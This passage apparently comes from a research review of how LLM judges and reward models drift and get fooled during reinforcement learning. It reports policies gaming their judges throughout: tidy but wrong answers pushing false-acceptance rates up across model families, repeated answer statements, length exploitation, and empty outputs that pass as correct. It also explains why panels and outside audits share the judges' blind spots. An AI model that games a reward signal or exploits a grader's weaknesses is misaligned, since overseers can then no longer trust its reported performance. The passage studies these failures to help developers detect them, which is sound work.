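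The two policies may also get different questions wrong. An improving policy will mostly fail on harder questions, where judges tend to make more mistakes, so *A*(*t*,0) could rise even if the policy's answers to any given question were no more convincing. Restricting the grid to questions that both policies got wrong reduces this problem. The grid also needs enough wrong answers to measure the interaction precisely. With 200 independent wrong answers from each policy, the 15-point interaction has a standard error of about 4 points, assuming that the judge's update never turned an acceptance into a rejection. With 50 from each, the standard error is about 8 points, and the interaction is hard to tell from chance.

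### What disagreement means without gold labels

Without gold labels, a developer can still fill in the grid with acceptance rates over all answers. These rates show where the judges disagree but not which is right, so a repair to the judge looks the same as a new mistake.

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the judge clearly improved during training. In its programming experiments, the reward model writes unit tests for the policy's code. Joint training raised the accuracy of these tests on LiveBench, a public benchmark, from 27.8% to 73.3%. A frozen copy of the starting reward model would often have disagreed with the trained one, and would more often have been wrong. The reward model's training signal included real outcomes, which probably explains the improvement. The better tests raised the policy's own accuracy only slightly, to 40.0% compared with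 38.8% under a fixed reward model.

Disagreement between a changing judge and a frozen one can still help a developer decide which answers to check. In their full method, Chen and Pan let the judge change for 250 steps and then saved a copy, which supplied the reward from then on. The original judge kept changing but was used only for comparison. When the two diverged unusually far, the method sent the outside panel the three images that the changing judge overrated most relative to the copy. Chen and Pan describe the copy as a stationary reference, not an absolute judgment of quality.

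With the panel scoring about one image in 16, this method reached 0.602 on GenEval, compared with 0.585 when the panel scored the same share on a fixed schedule. A run with no outside scores, which also lacked another component of the method, ended at 0.449. The comparison isn't exact, but most of the benefit seems to come from having outside scores at all. Selecting by disagreement misses mistakes that fool both versions of the judge equally, because they produce no signal.

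### When the weights stay frozen but the criteria change

A judge's verdicts depend on its instructions as well as its weights. Li tested this by giving the same Gemini model a stricter scoring prompt that included an instruction to choose the lower score when torn between two. On a 0-to-1 scale, average scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 across four criteria. For overall quality, only 26% of the individual scores stayed the same. A developer who checked only that the weights were identical would have missed the change.

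Some training methods change the criteria on purpose. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, trained Qwen3-8B both to answer questions and to write a rubric, a short list of grading criteria, for each question. A separate Qwen3-1.7B model scored the answers against the rubric, and its weights never changed. Training alternated between 50 steps on answering and 50 on writing rubrics. The reward for a rubric was

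0.7 × (score of preferred answer − score of other answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

One way of choosing the preferred answer was to pair the policy's current answer with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier and treat the later one as better, because the policy is supposed to be improving. If the policy is getting worse on some questions, this method rewards rubrics that favour the worse answers. Suppose the policy used to give the correct answer, 160 km, and now gives 150 km. A rubric that requires "the correct distance of 150 km" widens the score gap in favour of the later answer and earns a high reward. The small judge then approves the wrong answer even though its weights haven't changed.

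The rubrics did come to contain expected answers. The share of criteria that stated specific expected values rose from 6.9% with an untrained rubric writer to 19.3%, and the share consisting only of a short label fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. One rubric gave most of its weight to "the correct maximum area of 144". A correct stated value makes grading easy for a small judge, but the judge has little basis for rejecting an incorrect one.

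The benchmark results show no general collapse. The policy averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for the better of two versions that trained the rubric writer first and then froze it. That advantage is too small to establish that changing criteria are better than fixed ones. *EvoLM* describes its default method as combining three ways of choosing preferred answers, but its table of variations lists 69.3% for the earlier-versus-later comparison alone and 67.8% for all three together. A shorter account of the work, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-Evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, reports 70.0% with an even smaller judge, while *EvoLM* reports 67.9% for that judge.

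There is better evidence that the rubrics were useful beyond the policy that trained with them. With the rubric writer frozen, two other models trained with its rubrics reached slightly higher averages than they did with rubrics from GPT-4.1 (65.2% against 64.4% for Qwen3-4B, and 46.9% against 45.7% for Llama-3.1-8B).

To apply the grid to a system like this, a developer should treat the rubric writer and the small model together as the judge. *A*(*i*, *j*) is then the share of policy *i*'s wrong answers that the small model accepts when it uses rubrics from step *j*. Re-scoring with the small model and the current rubrics would not freeze the judge, because the rubrics are the part that could drift.

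## When is the outside judge fooled as well?

Re-scoring with an outside judge is useful only if that judge rejects the mistakes that the live judge has come to accept. Keeping the outside judge's weights fixed doesn't guarantee this. If a tidy but wrong solution ending in 150 km looks right to most language models, the outside judge may accept it on first reading, even though the policy never trained on that judge's verdicts.

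### Mistakes that carry over to other judges

Zhou tested this on the self-play model whose acceptance rate rose while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Judges from other model families, and larger judges from the same family, graded its answers to the 1,319 test questions before and after self-play. The paper lists each judge's FPR and the difference between its TPR and FPR, which gives the last column below.

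| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Correct answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

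These figures come from the random seed in which the panel was fooled least. Averaged over three seeds, the panel ended up accepting 65% of the wrong answers.

After self-play, Llama accepted 65% of correct answers and 57% of wrong ones, so its verdict was only weakly related to correctness. It looks the most resistant, but it had also become less likely to accept correct answers.

A developer without gold labels would have seen only each judge's overall acceptance rate. With accuracy at 20–21%, the table implies that this rate rose from 81% to 93% for Gemma, from 65% to 80% for Qwen3-14B, from 54% to 58% for Llama and from 50% to 57% for the panel. All of these outside checks would have indicated that the policy was improving, although it was not.

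A Gemma policy can also fool a Qwen judge. Qwen3-4B graded the answers of a Gemma policy that had trained on its own verdicts. In two runs where the Gemma judge's acceptance rate had inflated, Qwen's FPR rose from 35% to 62% and 64%. In a third run, where the acceptance rate had not inflated, Qwen's FPR fell to 31%, so further training alone doesn't explain the rise.

Judges share some blind spots before any such training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs for 120 recent coding problems and asked three judges, including Qwen3-1.7B itself, to grade them. All three accepted the same 16% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Self-play then seems to steer a policy towards blind spots like these. In the mathematics run, there were 255 questions where all three panel members accepted the policy's answer only after self-play. On 117 of those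 questions, no member had accepted the earlier answer.

### Why requiring unanimity fails

If three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will accept the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time. Zhou argues that judges without a reference answer can't achieve this because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. In the formal version, every wrong answer has a plausibility *s*, and judge *i* accepts it with probability q<sub>i</sub>(*s*), which never falls as *s* rises. Even if the judges decide independently once *s* is given,

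panel's FPR = average of q<sub>1</sub>(*s*) × q<sub>2</sub>(*s*) × q<sub>3</sub>(*s*) ≥ FPR<sub>1</sub> × FPR<sub>2</sub> × FPR<sub>3</sub>

Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers are clumsy and half are tidy, and each of three judges accepts 20% of the clumsy ones and 80% of the tidy ones. Each judge then has a false positive rate (FPR) of 50%. If the panel accepts an answer only when all three judges do, and their mistakes are independent within each kind of answer, it accepts 0.8% of the clumsy answers and 51.2% of the tidy ones. Its FPR is therefore 26%, compared with 12.5% if the judges' mistakes were unrelated overall. If training makes 90% of the wrong answers tidy, the panel's FPR rises to 46% even though no judge has changed.

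The same reasoning applies to majority voting and any other rule in which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection. The argument assumes that the judges share one standard of plausibility. It fails if a panel member rejects tidy mistakes by a different criterion, so the result is a warning only about panels of similar judges.

In Zhou's run, all three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers (55%) after self-play. If their mistakes had been independent at the same FPRs, all three would have accepted about 497 (47%). Most of the failure therefore came from the judges' high FPRs, which self-play had raised together. Measuring the correlation between the judges' mistakes on a single batch of answers would not reveal that rise.

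When Zhou trained the policy on the panel's unanimous verdict, the panel's FPR rose from 41% to 73% and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%. A policy that has to satisfy several judges at once may be more likely to learn mistakes that fool other judges too, which is a reason to be wary of an outside judge that resembles the ones supplying the reward.

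### How much of the bias the audit shares

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined the evidence behind claims that AI systems improve themselves. They include a formal statement of what happens when the grader used for an audit shares the errors of the judge used in training. For any version of the policy, write

training judge's score = true quality + *b* + noise

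audit grader's score = true quality + λ*b* + noise

Here *b* is the training judge's bias, meaning the amount by which it systematically overrates that policy. The coefficient λ measures how much of this bias the audit grader shares. It is 0 if the grader's errors are unrelated to *b*, and 1 if the grader is the same judge used in the same way. The expected gains then satisfy

audited gain − true gain = λ × (final *b* − initial *b*)

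The identity assumes that both scores are on the same scale and that the audit's remaining errors average to zero for every policy that training might select. Held-out questions make the second assumption more plausible, but they do not lower λ.

For example, suppose true accuracy rises by 5 percentage points during training and the bias rises by 15, so the reward rises by 20. With λ = 0.6, the measured gain in the audit is 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 14 points, nearly three times the true gain.

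A developer who sees only the 20 and the 14 can't work backwards to the 5. Rearranging the two equations gives

true gain = reward gain − (reward gain − audited gain) / (1 − λ)

The same two readings would mean a true gain of 14 points if λ = 0, but a true loss of 10 points if λ = 0.8. A small difference between the reward and the audit is therefore reassuring only if there is a separate reason to think λ is small.

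Chen and colleagues note that estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to *b*, such as an executable check or a fixed set of labelled answers. Zhou's answer key is such a reference, so the published rates allow a rough estimate. Dividing the rise in each outside judge's judge-truth gap by the rise in the policy's own judge's gap gives about 0.3 for Llama, 0.6 for Gemma, 0.8 for Qwen3-14B and nearly 1 for Qwen3-8B. These values come from one run on one kind of question and may not hold elsewhere.

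In this case the judges from other families shared less of the bias, though Gemma still shared more than half. Chen and colleagues stress that the model family doesn't determine λ, because judges from different families can share a bias and a different prompt can change how much of it a given model shares. The prompt made a large difference on Zhou's programming problems, where Llama-3.1-8B accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones under a strict prompt. Under a more balanced prompt it accepted 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones, so neither version was of much use.

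Averaging the scores of several outside judges doesn't solve the problem either. The average's λ is the mean of the individual judges' λ values, so adding judges reduces noise but not the bias they share.

### Counting independent judges

Researchers usually measure shared errors by marking each judge right or wrong on a set of labelled items and correlating those marks between judges. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information is roughly

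effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 human annotators was taken as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

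When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and its best single member scored 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable. But the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, a standard set of paired responses with known preferences.

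Better judges can be even less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right on 91–93% of them, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The main experiment used ten much weaker judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, and these counted as about 3.5.

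The errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the open-weight models. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. A higher effective number means that the judges duplicate each other less, which can happen because some of them are poor.

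The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to choose judges from different model families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Together, the 21 combinations were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models on RewardBench, where the correlation was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different providers. A developer would have to measure the correlation on their own task, which again requires gold labels.

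All these correlations come from stored items that no policy had trained on, so they probably understate the danger during training, when a policy's answers can raise every judge's FPR at once. Hossain and colleagues also injected errors into the judges and found that the correlation could fall while majority votes became less reliable, if the errors were concentrated in a small group of judges.

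### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself before scoring the answer, and to reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then found a procedure that worked, called commit-first judging. The judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and could accept only if the two matched. It accepted just 1.2% of the wrong answers, although it could see the policy's answer throughout, as it could in the first attempt.

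The test used 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. A stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, gave almost the same FPR on the full set of 1,319 questions and accepted 97% of the correct answers. Commit-first judging also worked with Llama-3.1-8B, whose FPR fell to 3.5%.

On the train question, a judge that has committed to 160 km will reject 150 km however tidy the working is. It can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so if its own answer doesn't depend on the policy's,

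FPR ≤ 1 − share of those questions that the judge solves correctly

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. Its FPR under the first prompt was 71.9%, far above that limit, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions were. Zhou calls this anchoring on the policy's answer. A developer with gold labels can run the same test on any judge by comparing its FPR with its error rate when it solves the questions alone.

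Blind solving also remained reliable when used as a reward. Over two rounds of self-play and three seeds, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. Rewarding the policy this way prevented the inflation, but its accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

Having a judge commit to its own solution first depends on the judge being able to solve the problems. Zhou tested this on programming tasks, where judges chose among 16 programs per problem. The gap was the share of chosen programs the judge accepted minus the share that passed the unit tests. Committing to a solution first reduced this gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The gap remained sizable even for capable judges, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

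The mathematics experiment was a favourable case because suppressing the policy's written reasoning had made the policy far weaker than the judge. Developers who train a policy on problems at the limit of what any model can do won't have a judge that much stronger.

When the judge shares the policy's weights, accepting only answers that match the model's own is close to rewarding agreement, and training on agreement led to the collapses described earlier. If training has made 150 km the model's most likely answer, the model will also give 150 km as the judge. Zhou acknowledges that the method assumes largely independent errors, and two rounds are too few to show whether that assumption still holds after training. A frozen solver from another model family is safer. In three runs with a Gemma policy and Qwen3-4B as the solver, the solver's FPR stayed at about 0.5%.

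Finally, a program must be able to compare the two answers, which is easy for whole numbers but hard for legal advice or an essay. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to grading criteria or executable tests instead, but leaves this to future work. Until someone shows that this works, human labels remain the main alternative for open-ended tasks.

### Judges that go out of date

An outside judge can also become less accurate when no policy has trained against it or a similar judge. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to an Olympiad-style mathematics problem. Some judges trained on solutions from older or smaller models that solved about 25% of the problems, and others on solutions from newer or larger models that solved about 45%. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct solution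 when shown the pair in both orders.

Singh and colleagues trained nine judges on the weaker models' solutions, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods. All nine scored 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the stronger models' solutions. Ageing explains only part of this drop, because the base models, which had not been trained as judges, also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points. The stronger models' mistakes were probably also harder to spot.

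Comparing old and new judges on the same solutions avoids that problem. Judges trained on the stronger models' solutions beat those trained on the weaker models' solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Ministral-8B, for example, rose from 53.3% to 60.9% with the most effective update. On the weaker models' solutions, the new judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old ones, so updating hurt their performance there only slightly, if at all.

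An outside judge could become less reliable in the same way as the policy improves during a training run. The experiment doesn't show which way the judge would err, because it measured choices between two solutions, not how often a judge accepts a wrong one. A single run may also change a policy by less than these two groups of models differ.

Retraining the outside judge on recent answers would address its ageing, but λ will rise if the live judge supplies the labels. A judge can also look better than it is when tested on familiar questions. The judge that best assessed the stronger solutions, based on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored 81.3% on questions from its training set and 71.1% on new ones.

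### Weak verifiers that trained good policies

Other evidence suggests that a judge's errors often do little harm. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks, using a fixed verifier to check which criteria in each task's rubric a response met. Three models that were more expensive than this verifier, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained policies as gold verifiers. The table shows some of the results for an 8-billion-parameter policy on difficult medical tasks.

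| Verifier used in training | Agreement with gold verifiers | Policy's score from gold verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |
| No training | | 0.16 |

Even LFM2, which agreed with the gold verifiers on barely half of the criteria, improved this policy. The same verifier ruined a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, whose responses shrank from about 800 tokens to about one. Qwen3-8B is the other exception. It agreed with the gold verifiers about as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but the policies trained on its verdicts all ended below their starting scores, including the one that started as Qwen3-8B itself. Plesner and colleagues could not explain why. They also ran no controlled repeats with different seeds, so small differences in the table may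 be due to chance.

These results are compatible with Zhou's. A rubric tells the verifier what to look for, so the verifier can rely less on whether a response seems plausible. A verifier's mistakes may also largely cancel out in training if they are scattered across many criteria and prompts, as in the earlier work on wrong majority votes. The runs lasted only about 100 steps on the medical tasks and 50 on the others, which may be too short for a policy to find a consistent weakness.

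However, the conclusion that the policies were good depends on the three gold verifiers. All three gave the same verdict on 81.5% of 454 medical criteria, and each pair agreed on 84–91%. This agreement doesn't show whether they are independent, because they could agree by all being right or by all making the same mistake. When they split on a yes-or-no criterion, at least one must be wrong, so their average error rate across the 454 criteria was at least 18.5% / 3, or about 6%. Any mistakes that all three made would raise this rate.

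Two human experts reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but 50 is too few to rule out an error rate of around 5%. In the closest measurement of independence, Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. That figure is only a guide, because the task was different and two of the models were newer ones from the same companies. The two Gemma verifiers that gave the best results on these tasks come from Google, as does Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the gold verifiers, although the scores average all three gold verifiers.

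A bias shared by the verifiers might show up in response length. On the legal and financial tasks, average response length grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000 limit, whichever verifier supplied the reward. The longer responses may have been more thorough, or the policies may have learned that verifiers favour length. Plesner and colleagues did not test which, and they caution that the gold verifiers may share biases with the training verifiers. They suggest that people judge the criteria on which the gold verifiers disagreed. But a mistake shared by all three gold verifiers would be among the 81.5% of criteria on which they agreed, so people would also need to check a sample of those.

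## How is the judge's accuracy tracked on the policy's current outputs?

An outside judge can share the live judge's mistakes, but a check against a known answer doesn't depend on how convincing the working looks. If developers keep the train question out of training and know that the answer is 160 km, a simple program can mark the policy's answer of 150 km wrong. They can then measure the live judge's error rates directly by comparing its verdicts with gold labels like this one, as long as the answers come from the current policy.

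### The procedure

1. Before training, reserve several hundred questions with gold labels. They should resemble the training questions in type and difficulty, and neither the policy nor the judge should train on them.
2. At fixed intervals, have the current policy answer them with the same sampling settings and length limit as in training.
3. Have the live judge grade the answers exactly as it does in training, with the same prompt, conversation format, number of votes and threshold. Save its score as well as its verdict.
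4. Attach the gold label to each answer.
5. Log the TPR, the FPR, the ranking quality and the calibration separately, along with the policy's accuracy and the number of right and wrong answers.
6. Keep the answers, so that a frozen copy of the judge can grade them too.

Checking one answer to each of many questions usually gives more information about the judge's accuracy than checking many answers to a few, because a judge that gets one answer to a question wrong tends to get others wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. At that correlation, the eight answers carry about as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent ones. The correlation could be different for a learned judge.

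If the training questions have an answer key, developers can avoid the extra sampling by checking every training answer against the key and logging the result without using it in the reward. But a live judge may memorize questions it has trained on, so reserved questions are the cleaner test.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

The simplest summary of a judge is the share of its verdicts that are right:

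judge accuracy = *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × (1 − FPR)

where *a* is the policy's accuracy, as before. Suppose the policy improves from 50% to 80% correct while the judge's FPR rises from 20% to 50%.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| TPR | 95% | 95% |
| FPR | 20% | 50% |
| Judge accuracy | 87.5% | 86% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 83% | 88% |
| TPR − FPR | 75 points | 45 points |

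The judge now accepts half of all wrong answers, but its accuracy has dropped by only 1.5 points. Wrong answers have fallen from half of the sample to a fifth, so mistakes on them affect accuracy less. If the judge's error rates had stayed the same, its accuracy would have risen to 92%. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, even went up.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues against using accuracy, precision or F1 to choose a judge for comparing models. It recommends Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The difference a judge measures between two models is J times the true difference in their accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, 8.3% of the test items were violations. Accuracy and F1 were higher for a judge that caught 57% of the violations than for one that caught 76%, but J was higher for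 the second judge (0.61 against 0.49).

J alone doesn't show how well a judge will work for training. A judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 50% has the same J as one with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 5%, but a policy can gain much more by exploiting the first judge's errors. The kind of error seems to matter even when the policy can't exploit it. In a coding experiment cited by *Checking the Checkers*, researchers injected random errors into the reward at a J of 0.3. The policy scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

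The TPR and FPR don't depend on the share of correct answers, but they can shift as an improving policy's mistakes become concentrated on hard questions. Developers can allow for this by sorting the reserved questions into difficulty bands before training starts, then logging the rates for each band. The FPR estimate also becomes less precise as the policy improves. With 500 answers, a policy that is 80% correct gives only 100 wrong ones, so an FPR of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

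### Ranking and calibration

Most learned judges produce a score before a verdict, and the score can show changes that don't appear in the verdicts. The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUC, which for a judge is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose a judge scores two correct answers 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. An update then changes the scores to 0.95 and 0.8 for the correct answers and 0.85 and 0.6 for the wrong ones. The order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.75. But if the judge accepts anything above 0.5, its FPR rises from 50% to 100%. For a judge that returns only 0 or 1, the AUC is (1 + J)/2, with ties counted as half, so it adds no information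 beyond the TPR and FPR.

A high AUC can also mean that the judge recognizes easy questions rather than good answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a network, called a critic, to predict from a partial or complete solution whether the final answer will be correct. When the critic had read only the first 256 tokens of each solution, its AUC was 0.958 over all solutions but 0.526, close to chance, among solutions to the same question. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the within-question AUC is more relevant. Measuring it requires several answers per question.

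A judge is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), developers sort answers into bins by score and find the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin. The ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

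A judge can have an ECE of zero and still be unable to tell correct answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, a judge that scores every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the gold label (1 or 0), so it penalizes poor ranking as well as poor calibration. Neither ECE nor the Brier score shows whether the judge's scores are too high or too low, so it helps to also log the average score minus the policy's accuracy. In the four-answer example, the update raises that difference from 0.1 to 0.3.

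### Why a stored test set misleads

A judge's accuracy on a stored test set can stay nearly the same while its error rate on the policy's current answers rises sharply. Suppose the stored wrong answers come from the starting policy, and 10% of them are tidy and 90% clumsy. The judge accepts 70% of the tidy mistakes and 10% of the clumsy ones, so its false positive rate (FPR) on this set is 16%. After further training, 80% of the policy's wrong answers are tidy, and the updated judge accepts 95% of tidy mistakes and 8% of clumsy ones. Its FPR is now 17% on the stored set but 78% on current answers.

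Yu et al. (2026) also warn in *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots, that a verifier can agree with people about ordinary attempts at a task but fail on the attempts that training moves the policy toward. This is consistent with the earlier cases in which a reward model's test accuracy failed to predict new exploits and an unchanged verifier made more errors as the policy changed.

The answers that fool a judge may also be too strange for anyone to have included in a test set. In one experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, 88% of the judge's false positives were empty outputs. In another, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

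Testing the judge on recent answers can still mislead if developers edit those answers first. Li and colleagues tested whether their critic could grade a policy limited to 1,024 tokens per solution. When they cut longer solutions down to that length, 88% of the ones the critic accepted were correct, compared with only 21% when the policy generated solutions under the limit. Fewer than 1% of the solutions generated under the limit were finished, so they looked unlike anything in the critic's training. Training under this limit raised the policy's accuracy on the training problems from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its accuracy on held-out problems, measured with a much longer limit, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

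### When a model grades its own work

The conversation format can change how a model rates its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as judges of code patches and other actions. For code correctness, a model wrote a patch for a real software issue and rated it from 0 to 10. The project's own tests supplied the gold label.

| How the judge saw the patch | AUC on its own patches | AUC on another model's patches |
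|---|---|---|
| New conversation, patch supplied by the user | 0.99 | not given |
| Follow-up question after the patch | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same reply as the patch | 0.89 | 0.99 |

A developer who tested this judge on other models' code would expect an AUC of 0.99 but get 0.89 in use. The bias appeared mainly when the patch was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Authorship alone doesn't explain the drop, because the judge did just as well on its own patches in a new conversation, and telling it that it had written a patch made little difference. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the false positive rate would probably worsen the most. Letting the model reason longer didn't reliably help.

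Khullar and colleagues are inconsistent about which models did the rating. In the text, they name Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge for the main comparison, but in a figure caption they describe GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, some of the difference between 0.89 and 0.99 may come from using two different judges. The comparison between a new conversation and a continued one is probably safer, since the code is the same in both. The study involved no training, so it doesn't show whether a training loop would make the bias worse.

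If a self-judging model grades each answer in the conversation that produced it, measuring its accuracy as a judge in a new conversation would overstate the quality of the reward. Having it grade in a new conversation during training too would avoid the bias with little extra work.

A model may also approve its own mistakes because it can't solve the question, rather than because it favors its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* compared how judges voted on their own answers and on another model's, for questions the judges got wrong. With this control, only 51% of the examples from earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. A high FPR inflates the reward whatever its cause, but a new conversation won't help if the judge can't solve the question.

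### A frozen critic with a drifting threshold

Two studies logged several of these measures during training, both with fixed judges. Li and colleagues first trained a policy against an answer key for 800 steps, while the critic learned from about 563,000 checked solutions. They then froze the critic and used it to reward a policy with 4 billion parameters, without an answer key:

reward = 1 if critic's score − length correction > 0.5215, otherwise 0

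The correction was necessary because the critic scored longer solutions lower than equally correct shorter ones. Li and colleagues fitted the correction and the threshold on 512 solutions from the starting policy, and the rule agreed with the answer key on 93.4% of them.

As a test of its reliability, the critic graded 1,024 of the policy's own solutions at each of a series of training steps. Its AUC showed no significant trend over 310 steps in the runs that stayed healthy. The threshold that best separated right from wrong solutions, measured on the uncorrected scores, moved between 0.33 and 0.64. The critic therefore still ranked solutions well, but no fixed cut-off remained the best one.

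At the start, the share of solutions that earned the reward exceeded the policy's true accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points. By step 300, the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. True accuracy on the training problems rose only from about 52% to 53–54%, so most of the increase in reward did not reflect better accuracy. If the TPR stayed the same, the FPR must have risen by roughly 7 to 10 points, which a developer who logged only the AUC would have missed.

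The harm to the policy was small. After 300 steps, one of the policies trained this way averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on the answer key and 40.0% for the starting policy.

Another run, in which the policy's reward was the corrected score itself instead of 0 or 1, did much worse, although most measures of the judge remained good. The policy's accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition problems rose to 29.2% and then fell to 16.2%. Yet the judge's AUC fell only from 0.968 to 0.932, and the average score stayed within 0.075 of the policy's accuracy on the training problems. By step 250, solutions stated their answer 68 times on average, up from fewer than two at the start, and nearly all solutions reached the length limit.

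The critic could still tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well in this run, but the reward also depended on length, and the policy learned to exploit that. Measures of a judge's accuracy can't detect this kind of failure on their own. Developers also need to measure the policy's accuracy on held-out questions, and someone should read a few of the answers.

### A calibrated judge over 25,600 answers

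*Calibrated Decision Rewards* followed calibration as well as ranking. The judge, a model with 26 billion parameters, read a problem and a solution and gave a probability that the final answer was correct. It saw the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and the experimenters averaged the two results to cancel any preference for one position. They then adjusted this probability *p* with two constants:

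score = σ(*a* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*)

Here σ again converts a number into a probability, and *a* is a fitted constant, not the policy's accuracy. The experimenters fitted both constants on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept them fixed. The policy wrote 256 answers at each of 100 training steps, or 25,600 per run. The experimenters checked every answer against the key but did not use the results in the reward.

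A comparison run used a judge with the same base model, prompt and kind of adjustment. This judge's score came from the probabilities it gave the two option letters.

| Measured on the policy's answers during training | Calibrated judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average score minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

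The two judges ranked answers almost equally well, but one had about half the calibration error of the other. This difference affected the measurements more than the policies. The policy trained with the better-calibrated judge reached 76.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, and the other reached 75.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Constant shifts in the scores don't affect GRPO, so a judge that underrates every answer equally does not harm training.

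The stable difference between score and accuracy is evidence against growing inflation in this run. The AUC and ECE are weaker evidence of stability, because they pool the answers from all 100 steps and could hide a decline near the end. The study used a single seed and only mathematics, and FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, also ran the test.

### What changes when the judge is live

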